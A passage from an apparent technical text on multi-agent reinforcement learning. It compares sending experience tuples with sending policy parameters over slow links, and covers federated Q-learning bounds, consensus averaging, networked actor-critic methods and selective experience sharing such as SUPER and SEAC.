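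Before sending joint tuples regularly over a slow link, agents can check whether they need each other's actions. They collect a modest batch of joint tuples and train two critics on it, one that takes the partner's actions as input and one that doesn't. If both predict returns about equally well, the partner's actions add little information beyond the state, and the agents can start with independent learning. The check is imperfect because the partner's actions may start to matter only once the agents are skilled enough to coordinate.

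### Agents that face the same kind of problem

In the ten buildings, each tuple is complete when the agent records it, and no agent needs a model of the others. The remaining choice is whether agents send their experience itself or the policy parameters learned from it.

Tuples are larger here than on the shared filter. Each must contain the flow, the water level, the valve setting and the reward, because the receiver has seen none of them. In a run of consecutive tuples, at 64 bits per number, each tuple takes 256 bits, four times as much as a valve setting alone. A filter policy is then the same size as about 1,100 tuples, so an inlet agent can receive either another agent's whole policy or 19 minutes of its raw records for the same number of bits. Early in training, 19 minutes may be a large part of the other agent's experience, and the records are the better choice. After a month, the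 policy reflects far more experience than any batch of records the link could carry in the time it takes to send the policy.

A policy is harder for the receiving agent to absorb than experience data. In early work, agents kept their estimates in tables, so one agent could copy single entries from another's table. *Experience Sharing Between Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) notes that this doesn't work with neural networks, because no single weight represents the value of one action in one situation. The receiver has to either adopt the other network whole or average it with its own.

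*Decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning for Network Level Traffic Signal Control* (2020) describes three ways for near-identical agents that control traffic lights to share what they learn. They can share all layers of a network, or share only the lowest layers and keep separate upper ones so that each junction develops its own policy. They can also pool their trajectories in a common replay memory, which makes the training data more varied. Agents that share only some layers need matching structure only in those layers.

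What agents should share also depends on the learning algorithm. Methods that train from a replay buffer, such as Q-learning and DDPG, can use tuples from any agent. Others, such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), improve a policy using experience that the same policy has just generated. For these methods, another agent's tuples are a biased sample that needs correction, so sharing parameters is simpler.

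### What Tan's hunters sent

Tan's 1993 study of hunters on a grid compared the options and also measured how much the hunters communicated. Each hunter senses the position of the nearest prey within a limited range, moves one cell at a time, and keeps a table with one value for each combination of sighting and move. In the task for sharing experience and policies, two hunters pursue one prey and either can capture it alone, so they share only to learn faster.

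In one of Tan's arrangements, a hunter that caught the prey sent the whole episode to its partner, which replayed it step by step to update its own table, so each hunter learned from twice as much experience. In another, the hunters replaced their tables with the average of the two every 10, 50 or 200 steps. In a third, one hunter kept a single table for both, and the other sent it sightings and rewards and received moves in return. The best averaging interval was 10 steps at one visual range and 50 at another, so an interval tuned for one task may not suit the next.

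The upper bounds on what each hunter sends per time step are

Episodes: (N − 1) × E

Policies: (N − 1) × P × F

N is the number of hunters, E is the number of bits for one sighting, move and reward, P is the size of the table in bits, and F is the number of exchanges per step. A hunter that sees four cells in each direction can have 81 different sightings, plus one for no prey in view. With four possible moves and two possible rewards, E is about 9 bits. The table has 328 entries, and if each lists its sighting, its move and a 32-bit value, P is about 13,000 bits. Two hunters that average their tables every 10 steps would each send about 1,300 bits per step, about 140 times as much as if they sent episodes.

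Tan did not equalize the number of bits the arrangements sent, but none of them clearly beat the others, so episodes are a better choice than averaged tables on a tight communication budget. Part of the gap in bits comes from sending whole tables, which is wasteful. Both hunters hold the same table right after an exchange, and each changes at most 10 entries in the next 10 steps. Sending only those entries would take about 40 bits per step, just four times as many as sending episodes. Neural networks don't offer the same saving, because a training step usually changes nearly all the parameters a little.

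The source of an episode mattered too. Novice hunters learned fastest from the episodes of an expert that always took the shortest path to the prey, although these episodes need no more bits per step than a novice's. A comparison between sending data and sending parameters therefore depends heavily on which data the agents send.

In Tan's experiments, a scout that could not catch prey sent a hunter its sighting and last move at every step, which took about 8 bits at the same visual range. The hunter used them to choose its own move when it saw no prey itself. Sightings helped most when two hunters had to close in on a prey together. Independent hunters each went straight for a prey, sometimes a different one, and failed. Hunters that could sense their partner learned more slowly at first, because they had many more situations to tell apart, but then overtook the independent ones. Hunters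 that also exchanged sightings eventually did best. Tan did not test shared episodes or policies on this joint task, so the experiments don't show how much pooled experience helps agents that depend on each other.

### The 2026 comparison of observations and parameters

Maisonhaute and colleagues ran a more recent comparison with their two hunters, which again had to close in on the prey together and could see only a limited distance. Each hunter trained its own policy with PPO under one of four arrangements: no communication, sharing observations, sharing policy parameters, or sharing both. To share parameters, each hunter broadcast its own and then replaced them with the average. To share observations, each hunter added what it received to what it could see itself.

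Over ten seeds, hunters that shared observations generally earned more, because one hunter that saw the prey could bring the other to it. Maisonhaute and colleagues note that even a well-trained pair can fail if one hunter never finds the prey. Sharing parameters raised median performance and made runs more consistent, because an improvement in one hunter's policy spread to the other.

The hunters used shared observations to make decisions, and no arrangement let a hunter train on its partner's records, so the study did not compare sharing policies with sharing experience tuples. It also did not equalise the number of bits sent. The policy network has two hidden layers of 32 units, so the connections between them alone amount to 1,024 numbers, while an observation in a task like this is probably only a few. But hunters that rely on shared observations have to keep sending them for as long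 as they hunt, whereas parameter messages can stop when training ends.

Better observations don't always help an agent that has yet to learn. In *Hurts to Be Too Early*, Naghizadeh, Gorlatova and colleagues analysed two agents that earn a reward only if both choose the action that fits the current state. Agent 1 always sees the state correctly, and agent 2 does so with probability β. They proved that telling agent 2 the true state raises the immediate reward if and only if agent 2's policy already leans towards the right action.

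Suppose agent 2 observes the state correctly with probability β = 0.7 and picks the action that fits its observation 73 per cent of the time. It then acts correctly 59 per cent of the time on its own observations and 73 per cent of the time if it receives the true state. If training starts badly and it picks the fitting action only 27 per cent of the time, it acts correctly 41 per cent of the time on its own observations, because their errors sometimes cancel the errors in its policy. Receiving the true state lowers that to 27 per cent, so this agent needs a better policy before better information can help it. The model has only two states and two actions, but it gives a reason to send learning messages first on a new link and add messages for acting later.

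Neither Tan nor Maisonhaute and colleagues, then, show what policies and tuples achieve for the same number of bits. A fair test on the separate filters would give both methods the same link. One group would send a policy every 1,100 steps or so, the other would send one tuple per step, and both would use the same learning algorithm, several seeds and more than one link speed. Until someone runs such a test on the task at hand, the purpose of sharing is a better guide than any general ranking:

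| Situation | What to send for learning |
|---|---|
| Agents in different roles affect each other's results | Joint tuples and the latest policies |
| The same, but policies are too large for the link | Joint tuples, from which each agent fits a model of its partners |
| The same, but the partners have finished learning | Joint tuples, and each partner's policy once |
| An agent cannot observe the reward it should learn from | Tuples that include the reward |
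| Partners' actions turn out to add little to the critic's predictions | Nothing at first; test independent learning |
| Similar agents with separate problems and identical networks | Policy parameters or tuples, whichever teaches more per bit |
| Similar problems, but different networks | Tuples |
| Similar problems, and an algorithm that learns only from its own fresh experience | Policy parameters |
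| Agents with good policies that lack information when they act | Neither policies nor tuples; they need current observations |

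## Sending parameters: averaging what similar agents have learned

The ten inlet agents in ten buildings can pool what they have learned without sending any records. Each agent trains on its own filter for a while, and then all ten replace their parameters with the mean of the ten sets. This is called federated learning when a server computes the mean and the raw data stays on the devices that collected it.

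### Averaging through a server

The easiest version to follow is federated Q-learning. Q-learning estimates, for each state s and action a, the return Q(s, a) from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. If there are few states and actions, the estimates fit in a table, and the policy is to pick the action with the highest entry. Woo, Joshi and Chi (2023), in *The Blessing of Heterogeneity in Federated Q-Learning*, analysed this loop for K agents:

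1. All agents start the round with the same table.
2. For τ steps, each agent k updates its own copy from its own records: Q_k(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q_k(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q_k(s′, a′)]. Here η is the learning rate, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state s′.
3. Each agent uploads its table.
4. The server averages the tables entry by entry, Q(s, a) = (1/K) Σ Q_k(s, a), and sends the result back.

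Suppose two agents both start with an entry of 10 for "filter half full, inlet half open", with η = 0.1 and γ = 0.95. Agent 1 tries that setting, earns a reward of 1 and reaches a state whose best entry is 12. Its target is 1 + 0.95 × 12 = 12.4, so its entry rises to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 12.4 = 10.24. Agent 2 tries the same setting in its own building, earns the same reward and reaches a state whose best entry is 8. Its target is 8.6, so its entry falls to 9.86. The server averages the two entries to get 10.05, and both agents download it. A single agent that held both records and used the mean of the two targets would also reach 10.05.

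The match is exact because each agent made only one update before averaging. With more updates in between, the maximum in the formula can make the targets too high. Suppose two valve settings are both truly worth 10. Agent 1's noisy estimates are 11 and 9, and agent 2's are 9 and 11. Each agent uses its higher estimate for its next target, so both use 11. If they had averaged first, both would have used 10. Averaging afterwards can't remove the error, because both agents' targets are too high.

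### How many records a message replaces

A table message holds one number per state and action, so, like a policy message, it doesn't get bigger as the agent gains experience. The 256-bit tuples one filter agent collects in a month would take up as much space as about 2,300 policies, but the policy it has learned from them is still one message.

Agents usually average many times, so the interval between averages matters. If the ten agents share tuples through a server, each one uploads its own and downloads those of the other nine every second, which takes 2,560 bits. If they average policies, each uploads one policy and downloads one, which takes 581,632 bits per round regardless of the number of agents. Averaging uses fewer bits if rounds are more than about four minutes apart. With a hundred agents, the threshold is 23 seconds. If the ten agents also average their critics, which are much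 larger, it is about 32 minutes.

Some methods send more than the parameters. The natural policy gradient, which rescales each policy update to account for how strongly each parameter affects behaviour, uses a matrix with d² entries for d parameters. For the filter policy's 4,544 parameters, that is about 20.6 million entries, which would take roughly 70,000 slots to send, compared with 16 for the parameters. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a federated version that estimates the rescaled update from messages whose size grows with d instead of d².

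### What more agents buy

The main theoretical result on averaging is the linear speed-up: K agents each need about 1/K of the samples that one agent would need to reach the same accuracy. For the loop above, Woo and colleagues proved that each agent needs at most on the order of

S A / (K (1 − γ)⁵ ε²)

samples, leaving out constants and logarithms. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and ε is the largest error allowed in any table entry. Doubling the number of agents halves each agent's share, while halving the error quadruples it. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the agent has to look, which is 20 for the filter.

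The agents also have to average often enough. Salgia and Chi (2024), in *The Sample-Communication Complexity Trade-off in Federated Q-Learning*, proved a lower bound for algorithms that average Q-tables at intervals. To gain any speed-up from adding agents, they need on the order of 1/(1 − γ) rounds, and each agent has to send on the order of S A/(1 − γ) bits, again up to logarithms. With fewer rounds, the overestimation from the local maximum dominates the error.

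Their own algorithm, Fed-DVR-Q, reaches this bound. Between messages, each agent makes one update from a large batch of records instead of many small updates, so the overestimation doesn't build up. The agents then send the change in the table at reduced precision. *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (Jiao, Woo and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to agents that maximise their mean reward per step, without discounting. In that paper's result, h measures how much the starting state matters in the long run.

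| Result | Samples per agent | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Woo and colleagues, discounted | S A / (K (1 − γ)⁵ ε²) | K / (1 − γ) |
| Salgia and Chi, discounted | S A / (K (1 − γ)³ ε²) | 1 / (1 − γ) |
| Jiao and colleagues, mean reward | S A h³ / (K ε³) | h / ε |

In the two later results, the number of rounds doesn't grow with the number of agents. In the mean-reward case, though, halving ε, the error in the estimated best mean reward, doubles the rounds. To guarantee a policy within ε of the best one, Jiao and colleagues need a number of samples that grows with 1/ε⁵.

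The lower bound doesn't apply to agents that send tuples or to agents that only evaluate a fixed policy. Evaluating a fixed policy involves no maximum, so errors in opposite directions cancel, and Salgia and Chi cite earlier proofs that averaging once is enough for a linear speed-up.

These formulas describe how communication and sampling scale, but they are poor guides to the actual amounts needed. For a filter with 1,000 table entries, ten agents, and a permitted error of 0.1 in entries that can reach 20, the settings in Salgia and Chi's proof require 729 uploads per agent, assuming a learning rate of 0.5 and a 5 per cent chance of failure. Between most of these uploads, each agent has to draw about 193,000 fresh samples of every entry, which would take six years at one sample per second. Salgia and Chi's experiments with 5 to 25 agents matched the predicted scaling, with samples per agent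 falling as 1/K and communication staying flat. The test problem had only three states and two actions, and they built it from the hard case in their proof.

The results in the table also assume that every agent faces the same environment and can sample any state and action at will, which in practice requires a simulator. A real agent updates only the entries it visits. Woo and colleagues covered this case and found that it is enough for the agents to visit every state and action between them. For example, one agent may keep its filter nearly full and another nearly empty, and each can learn about the states the other visits.

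Equal averaging works badly with such differences. Suppose an entry starts at 0 for both agents and its target is always 10. After 20 visits with η = 0.1, agent 1's entry is 8.8, while agent 2 has never visited it and still has 0. The plain mean is 4.4. In the worst case, this cancels the whole speed-up. To correct for this, Woo and colleagues weight each agent's entry by (1 − η)^(−n), where n is its number of visits since the last average. Agent 1 then gets 89 per cent of the weight and the result is 7.8. The agents also have to send their visit counts, which doubles the number of values in the message.

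Results for methods that don't use tables are more recent. *Provably Efficient Federated Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) covers agents whose value estimates are weighted sums of fixed features. The agents share summary statistics but not raw trajectories. With M agents, each agent's regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy, falls as 1/√M. This is the linear speed-up in another form, because error falls as one over the square root of the number of samples. No comparable guarantee exists for neural networks. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, note that complete results on how much data is necessary exist only for relatively basic settings.

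### Averaging without a server

If there is no server, each agent mixes its parameters with those of the neighbours it can reach. With φ_i for agent i's parameters, one round is

φ_i ← Σ_j W_ij φ_j

where the sum runs over agent i and its neighbours, and the weights W_ij add up to 1. Repeated rounds bring all agents to the same values, a process called consensus. A common choice is the Metropolis weights, which give a neighbour 1/(1 + the larger of the two agents' neighbour counts) and leave the rest to the agent itself. Agents only need to know their neighbours' counts to compute them.

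Suppose three agents stand in a line, and only the middle one can reach both others. Their values for one parameter are 12, 9 and 3, with a mean of 8. The Metropolis weights are 1/3 for each neighbour, so the outer agents give their own values a weight of 2/3. The values become 11, 8 and 5 after one round, 10, 8 and 6 after two, and 9.3, 8 and 6.7 after three. The first agent needs six rounds to get within a tenth of its original distance from the mean. Averaging through a server would take one upload and one download per agent. If each agent instead took the plain mean of the values it can see, the group would settle on 8.14, because the middle agent's value would count for more.

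Each round sends a full set of parameters over every link, so agents rarely run consensus to completion. They usually run one or a few rounds, train a little more, and average again. *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2022) describes a variant called gossip that needs even less communication. In each round, every agent picks one partner and moves its own parameters halfway towards the partner's.

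### Networked actor-critic methods

*Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* applied consensus to agents that do affect each other. Every agent sees the full state and everyone's actions but only its own reward, and the aim is the highest average reward across the team. At each step, agent i updates its critic parameters ω_i with its own reward and then mixes them:

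ω̃_i = ω_i + β δ_i ∇Q(s, a; ω_i), then ω_i ← Σ_j W_ij ω̃_j

Here β is the step size, and δ_i is the gap between the critic's estimate and a better-informed one that includes the reward r_i. Each agent then improves its own actor with the mixed critic and never sends the actor. This suits agents in different roles. Suppose the filter's inlet agent earns a reward for inflow and the outlet agent earns one for keeping the filter half full. The reward is an added term in the update, so if both agents start from the same critic, averaging their updates gives the same result as one update with the average reward. Each agent thus learns what is good for the pair without seeing the other's reward.

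The method uses a lot of bandwidth if the aim is only to spread rewards. One filter critic takes as many bits as nine hours of rewards sent once per second, and the algorithm sends a critic at every step. Agents that see the same states and actions could send each other the rewards instead. The main argument for sending critics is privacy, since no agent reveals its reward function.

The proof of convergence holds only for linear critics. *Distributed Value Decomposition Networks with Networked Agents* (2025) lists three more limits. Every agent must see the full state and all actions. The agents learn from each sample as it arrives, which makes poor use of data. They may also settle on a poor Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own.

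Varela, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Networked Agents in the Dark*, dropped the requirement that agents see everything. If agents have different observations, averaging their critics no longer produces an estimate of the team's value. So the agents also average the targets that their critics train on. For each time step, agent i computes

y_i = r_i + γ V(o_i′; ω_i)

where o_i′ is what agent i observes next and V is its critic's estimate of the return from there. The agents mix these numbers with their neighbours for several rounds and then train their own critics and actors towards the result. In a game of tag, three agents chase a faster prey and only the one that catches it gets the 10 points. With fully mixed targets, the catch adds about 3.3 to each agent's target, so an agent that blocked the prey's escape also learns that this was useful. The agents also average actor and critic parameters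 from time to time.

A target message contains one number for each time step in a round, so its size grows with the amount of experience, unlike that of a parameter message. It also doesn't require the agents to have the same kind of network.

Varela and colleagues compared four actor-critic methods on six tasks with ten random seeds each. These are the scores on the hardest foraging task, where some fruit is too heavy for one agent to pick up, and on tag:

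| Method | Foraging | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| Central critic that sees all observations | 0.53 | 26.6 |
| Averaged targets, critics and actors | 0.52 | 26.1 |
| Averaged critics, as in the 2018 method | 0.41 | 19.6 |
| Independent learners | 0.45 | 19.1 |

On all six tasks, the full method came close to the central critic, even though the links between agents changed at random. Averaging only the critics scored lower than independent learning on all three foraging tasks, which supports the argument that critics with different inputs don't average well. In ablation tests, averaging the targets made a clear difference, especially in tag.

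The evidence for their Q-learning version is weaker. In tag it scored 15.8, against 15.5 for independent learners and 23.3 for a central method. Independent learners had the best average on the other two tasks in that family. The teams were also small, with two to four learning agents.

### Different environments and different roles

If the ten filters differ, for instance because some buildings have narrower pipes, the same valve setting has different results and no single set of parameters is right for all of them. Mangold, Berthier and Moulines (2025), in *Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents*, analysed this for SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that learns the value of the policy the agent is currently following. They measure the differences by the largest gap between agents' next-state probabilities and the largest gap between their rewards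 for the same state and action. They found that the agents still get a nearly linear speed-up, but converge to a compromise set of parameters.

A one-parameter example shows how the compromise arises. Agent 1 adjusts θ in the direction 12 − θ and Agent 2 in the direction 12 − 3θ, so on their own they would settle at 12 and 4. If they average after every small step, θ stops moving when the two directions cancel, which is at 6. If each trains until it settles and they then average, they get 8. The result depends on how long the agents train between averages, an effect known as client drift. Short local training or small step sizes keep it near 6. Neither 6 nor 8 is right for either agent, and adding more agents only makes the compromise more precise.

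Averaging parameters does more harm when agents need different roles. Chen and colleagues recount an example in which a team is split into two fixed halves and each agent chooses 0 or 1 once. The team earns 1 only if everyone in one half chooses 0 and everyone in the other half chooses 1. Agents with separate policies can always earn 1. If all agents follow the same policy, the best they can do is each choose independently with equal probability, which earns on average 1/2 with two agents, 1/8 with four and 1/512 with ten.

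Chen and colleagues also proved that sharing one policy does not reduce performance when the agents have the same set of actions, swapping any two agents leaves the environment's behaviour unchanged, and each agent sees the whole situation from its own viewpoint. Agents that spread out over landmarks meet these conditions if each one sees the others' positions relative to its own. The same policy then sends two agents to different landmarks because they see different things.

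The shared water filter does not meet these conditions. Both agents read the same two measurements and output one valve setting, so their networks have the same shape and can be averaged without raising an error. But the two valves need different settings in heavy flow, and an averaged policy would give both the same one. Adding an input that identifies the valve would let one network learn both roles.

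Averaging fails visibly when the networks don't match. Varela and colleagues point out that agents need the same kind of observations to average their critics, and the same kind of actions to average their actors. Agents that don't meet these requirements can exchange targets instead of parameters.

Averaging policies can be harmful even among interchangeable agents. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with 15 or more agents, averaging helped when agents communicated sparingly. But when every agent averaged with every other in a predator-and-prey task, the team did worse than without policy averaging. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents with nearly identical policies explore less and settle on poorer solutions.

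### When the average is worse than either parent

Two neural networks can represent the same policy with their units in a different order. Suppose a network with two hidden units opens the valve by the flow minus the water level. In agent 1's network, the first unit passes on the flow with an output weight of +1, and the second passes on the level with −1. Agent 2's network has the same units in the opposite order, so it behaves identically. Averaging the two networks gives each unit an output weight of 0, the mean of +1 and −1, so the averaged network always keeps the valve shut.

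Q-tables and linear critics with shared features don't have this problem, because each entry or weight means the same thing to every agent. This is one reason the theory above doesn't simply carry over to neural networks.

Researchers measure the damage with the loss barrier. *Improving Model Fusion by Training-time Neuron Alignment with Fixed Neuron Anchors* (2024) defines it as the largest gap between the loss (error) of a blended network and the same blend of the two parents' losses:

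max over α of L(α w₁ + (1 − α) w₂) − [α L(w₁) + (1 − α) L(w₂)]

Here w₁ and w₂ are the two sets of parameters and α runs from 0 to 1. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) reports a clear barrier near the midpoint for separately trained image classifiers. Reordering the units of one network to match the other before averaging removed the measured barrier. Agents could do the same without sending extra data, since the receiver has both networks.

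Reordering may not be enough for small networks. *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) found that reordering removed the barrier in sufficiently wide networks but found no reordering that did so in narrower ones, which suggests that the narrower networks had learned different solutions. Policies for small devices tend to be narrow, and the filter policy has only 64 units per layer. Both findings come from image classification, so it is an open question how well reordering works for policies and critics.

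Keeping the agents' units aligned is easier than realigning them later. In the federated loop, all agents start each round from the same parameters, so their units have little time to drift into different positions. Agents that have trained separately for a month should not average their networks directly. Instead, one of them could send its policy to the others as a common starting point, and they could average regularly from then on.

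Agents can also test an average before they adopt it. Each agent sets aside some recent records and compares its own critic's prediction error on them with the averaged critic's. A policy is harder to check on old records, so the agent has to run the averaged policy briefly and compare its rewards with those of its own policy. If performance drops after every average and recovers during local training, the agents are probably too different to average or are averaging too rarely.

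## Sending data: choosing which experience is worth transmitting

Agents whose networks are too different to average can still learn from each other's experience, because a tuple has the same form whatever network trains on it. But each of the ten inlet agents produces a new tuple every second, and a slow link may carry only a few of them. In several experiments, agents that sent a small, well-chosen part of their experience did as well as or better than agents that sent everything.

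### What a received tuple can be used for

When inlet agent 1 trains on one of agent 2's tuples with Q-learning, the target r + γ max Q₁(s′, a′) takes the reward r and next state s′ from agent 2 and the value estimates Q₁ from agent 1. The formula doesn't include agent 2's policy, which affects which settings appear in the records but not how an identical filter responds to a given setting. Q-learning, its neural-network version DQN (deep Q-network) and DDPG can therefore train directly on tuples from similar agents. This no longer holds if the target adds up real rewards over several steps, because agent 2 chose the actions after the first.

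Policy-gradient methods such as PPO need a correction because they average their updates over the recorded actions, making each action more or less likely depending on how well it turned out. That average is correct only if the actions occur in the records as often as the agent's own policy would choose them.

The usual correction is an importance weight. For an action a that agent 2 chose after observing o, agent 1 multiplies the record's contribution by

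w = π₁(a | o) / π₂(a | o)

which is the probability that agent 1 would have chosen the action divided by the probability that agent 2 would. Suppose that in some state an open valve earns 10 and a closed one earns 5. Agent 1 opens the valve 20 per cent of the time, so it earns 6 on average. Agent 2 opens it 80 per cent of the time, and its records average 9. The weights are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for records with an open valve and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for the others. In 100 of agent 2's records, the 80 open ones now count as 20 and the 20 closed ones count as 80, and the weighted average is 6.

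The weights get unreliable when the policies differ a lot. If agent 2 opened the valve 99 per cent of the time, a record with a closed valve would have a weight of 80, and the 1 per cent of records with a closed valve would supply about 80 per cent of the total weight. The sender also has to attach the probability with which it chose the action, because the receiver can't work it out without the sender's policy. Sending that probability as a 64-bit number makes a 256-bit filter tuple a quarter longer.

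### Sharing everything

Shared Experience Actor-Critic (SEAC) is an early deep-learning method of this type. In *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020) tested it on tasks where rewards are rare. Each agent trains its own actor and critic on its own latest experience and, with importance weights, on that of the other agents. The agents need the same kinds of observations and actions, but their rewards may differ.

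These are some of the results, averaged over five seeds:

| Task | Independent learners | One policy for all agents | Shared experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three predators catch a prey together | −0.04 | −0.04 | 1.93 |
| Cooperative foraging, two agents | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Small warehouse, four robots | 40.1 | 36.8 | 45.1 |
| Large warehouse, four robots | 13.8 | 9.5 | 24.0 |

Sharing experience helped most where rewards were hardest to find, and made no significant difference on the easiest foraging task. Christianos and colleagues think sharing helps partly because the agents improve at about the same rate. When the warehouse robots learned independently, the first one to learn to deliver took the available requests, which left the others with little to learn from. Agents that shared experience could also specialise, unlike agents with a single common policy.

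Christianos and colleagues recorded the importance weights in a warehouse task, where they mostly stayed between 0.5 and 1.5. The agents' policies were therefore similar but not identical, which favours this method.

SEAC does nothing to save bandwidth, since every agent uses every other agent's data. Christianos and colleagues also tried sharing all experience between Q-learning agents, which need no importance weights, but this helped less than it did in SEAC.

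### Sending only the surprising tuples

Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren (2024) suspected that indiscriminate sharing caused the weak Q-learning result. *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* presents their method, SUPER (Selective Multi-Agent Prioritized Experience Relay), which adds one step to DQN. After collecting new tuples, each agent sends the most surprising ones to the others, which add them directly to their replay buffers.

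The measure of surprise is the size of the prediction error, which is the gap between the Q-learning target and the current estimate:

|r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)|

Single-agent methods already use this number to decide which stored tuples to replay more often.

An agent sets a target share, the fraction of its tuples that it aims to send. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested three rules for reaching it:

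- The quantile rule keeps the errors of the last 1,500 tuples and sends a new tuple if its error would rank within the target share. At 10 per cent, the tuple has to be among the top 150.
- The Gaussian rule keeps only the mean and spread of recent errors and sends a tuple if its error is more than c standard deviations above the mean. The agent picks c as if the errors followed a normal distribution, so c is 1.28 for a target of 10 per cent and 2.33 for 1 per cent.
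- The stochastic rule sends tuples at random, with a probability that rises with the error.

The quantile rule came close to its targets, except at the lowest setting of 0.0001, where the top share of 1,500 tuples is less than one tuple. The Gaussian rule never sent much less than 1 per cent of tuples, even when the target was far lower, probably because prediction errors have a longer tail than a normal distribution. If the errors followed an exponential distribution, the rule would send 10.2 per cent at a target of 10 per cent, but 0.9 per cent at a target of 0.01 per cent. On a slow link, that overshoot would create a backlog, so agents that use the Gaussian rule should count what they actually send.

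The stochastic rule did worse than the quantile rule at low sharing rates and early in training. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that an agent decides only once whether to send each tuple, so a valuable tuple that it skips by chance never reaches the others.

Selection also makes each tuple larger. Most selected tuples are not consecutive, so the agent can no longer save space by sending each state only once. A filter tuple must then include both states in full, which raises its size from 256 bits to 384. Sending 10 per cent of the tuples therefore takes about 15 per cent of the bits needed to send them all.

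### The Pursuit experiments

The main test was Pursuit, a grid game in which eight pursuers hunt 30 randomly moving evaders. At least two pursuers must surround an evader to earn the main reward. With a target share of 10 per cent and the quantile rule, the pursuers scored 454.5 after 800,000 training steps, compared with 181.4 for the same learners without sharing.

Sending fewer tuples was not enough on its own, and neither was choosing them better. Pursuers that sent everything or a small random sample did not do significantly better than pursuers that sent nothing. The same was true in a battle game between two teams.

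Gerstgrasser and colleagues then varied the target share from 0.0001 to 1 and measured scores after one to two million steps, using five seeds per setting. Scores peaked at shares of about 0.01 to 0.1. Pursuers that shared everything ended with slightly lower scores than those that shared nothing. Early in training, even very low shares gave a clear improvement.

This is good evidence that more data isn't always better, but the location of the peak comes from one game with one buffer size. The comparison with SEAC is less informative because SEAC discards its data after use, so it was likely to need more steps than a method with a replay buffer. It scored below independent DQN in Pursuit after 800,000 steps and caught up only after about eight million.

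### Why more data can hurt

A received tuple takes up space in the receiver's buffer and a place in its training samples. The Pursuit agents had buffers of 120,000 tuples, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues left the other settings unchanged when they added sharing. For eight agents, the arithmetic is:

| Target share | Received tuples per own tuple | Part of the buffer that comes from others | Time steps a full buffer covers |
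|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 120,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 7% | 112,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 41% | 71,000 |
| 1 | 7 | 88% | 15,000 |

With full sharing, the buffer overwrites old tuples eight times faster, and only one tuple in eight shows the results of the agent's own choices. An agent needs its own tuples to correct its mistakes. If agent 1 wrongly estimates that a nearly closed inlet is best at high flow, and no other agent tries that setting, only agent 1's own attempts can correct the estimate.

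*The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) tested a related setting, in which ten learners trained on shared data in 55 Atari games and four simulated robot tasks. Individual learners could do much worse than a single agent trained in the ordinary way. The paper attributes the loss to the small proportion of data that each learner generated itself, and to the difficulty of learning from data that other policies generated.

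A larger buffer, or a fixed quota of the agent's own tuples in each training sample, might therefore move the peak towards more sharing, and neither change itself uses any bandwidth.

The number of agents matters too. Dahal and Vaezi (2025), in *Selective Experience Sharing in Reinforcement Learning Enhances Interference Management*, simulated two mobile-phone base stations learning to set their transmission power and beam direction, and found that sharing all experience worked best. With only two agents, half of each agent's data is still its own, which may explain the difference from Pursuit.

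Their method shares a tuple only if interference from the neighbouring cell exceeds −110 dBm, roughly the noise level. The agents sent nothing about 75 per cent of the time and still reached 98 per cent of the data rate achieved with full sharing. The reward function penalises interference above the same threshold, so the agents were mainly exchanging examples of what to avoid. Because the rule doesn't use prediction errors, it works from the start of training, when an untrained network's errors are a poor guide to which tuples matter. However, someone must know in advance which events matter.

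### Where surprise is a poor guide

SUPER ranks tuples by the sender's error, but their value depends on what the receiver already knows. If agent 2 has never seen heavy flow, its first heavy-flow tuples have large errors, so SUPER ranks them highly even if agent 1 has seen thousands like them. Gerstgrasser and colleagues call their measure a heuristic and don't expect it to work between very different agents. They suggest the sender could learn to predict each receiver's error, though that error keeps changing as the receiver learns.

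Sending only the most surprising tuples also biases the data agents receive. Suppose a valve setting earns a reward of 1 nine times out of ten and 0 the tenth time. Ten agents each try it ten times, get nine successes and one failure, and learn to expect 0.9. A success then has a prediction error of 0.1 and a failure 0.9, so at a target share of 10 per cent each agent sends only its failure. Agent 1 now holds its own ten results plus nine failures from the others, and its average reward for the setting falls from 0.9 to 0.47.

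Under the stochastic rule, the sender could attach the probability with which it sent each tuple, and the receiver could weight each tuple by the inverse of that probability to correct for the uneven selection. The quantile rule never sends the ordinary tuples, so weighting can't correct for their absence. The Pursuit results show that selection can help despite this distortion, but the distortion is a reason for caution when outcomes are noisy, for example when a faulty level sensor produces large errors that never shrink.

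### Agents that learn a model of their environment

Some agents learn a world model, which predicts what will happen, and then practise on its predictions. Such an agent could send real experience, which improves a receiver's world model, or imagined sequences, on which a receiver can train its actor and critic.

Zeng and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Information Sharing for Training Decentralized Multi-Agent World Models*, compared the two in small StarCraft battles. Agents used the experience they received to train the parts of the model that predict rewards, the end of the battle, available actions and the next internal state. They trained the parts that reconstruct an agent's own observations and actions only on that agent's data.

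The agents ranked experience by how badly the model predicted it. The four predictors had errors on different scales, so each agent subtracted the recent mean of each error and divided by its recent standard deviation. It then ranked each tuple by the largest of the four results. For example, if the reward error has a recent mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01, an error of 0.06 scores 4, and the tuple ranks high even if the other three errors are normal. For imagined sequences, the agents used the critic's error alone. In both cases, they then applied SUPER's Gaussian rule.

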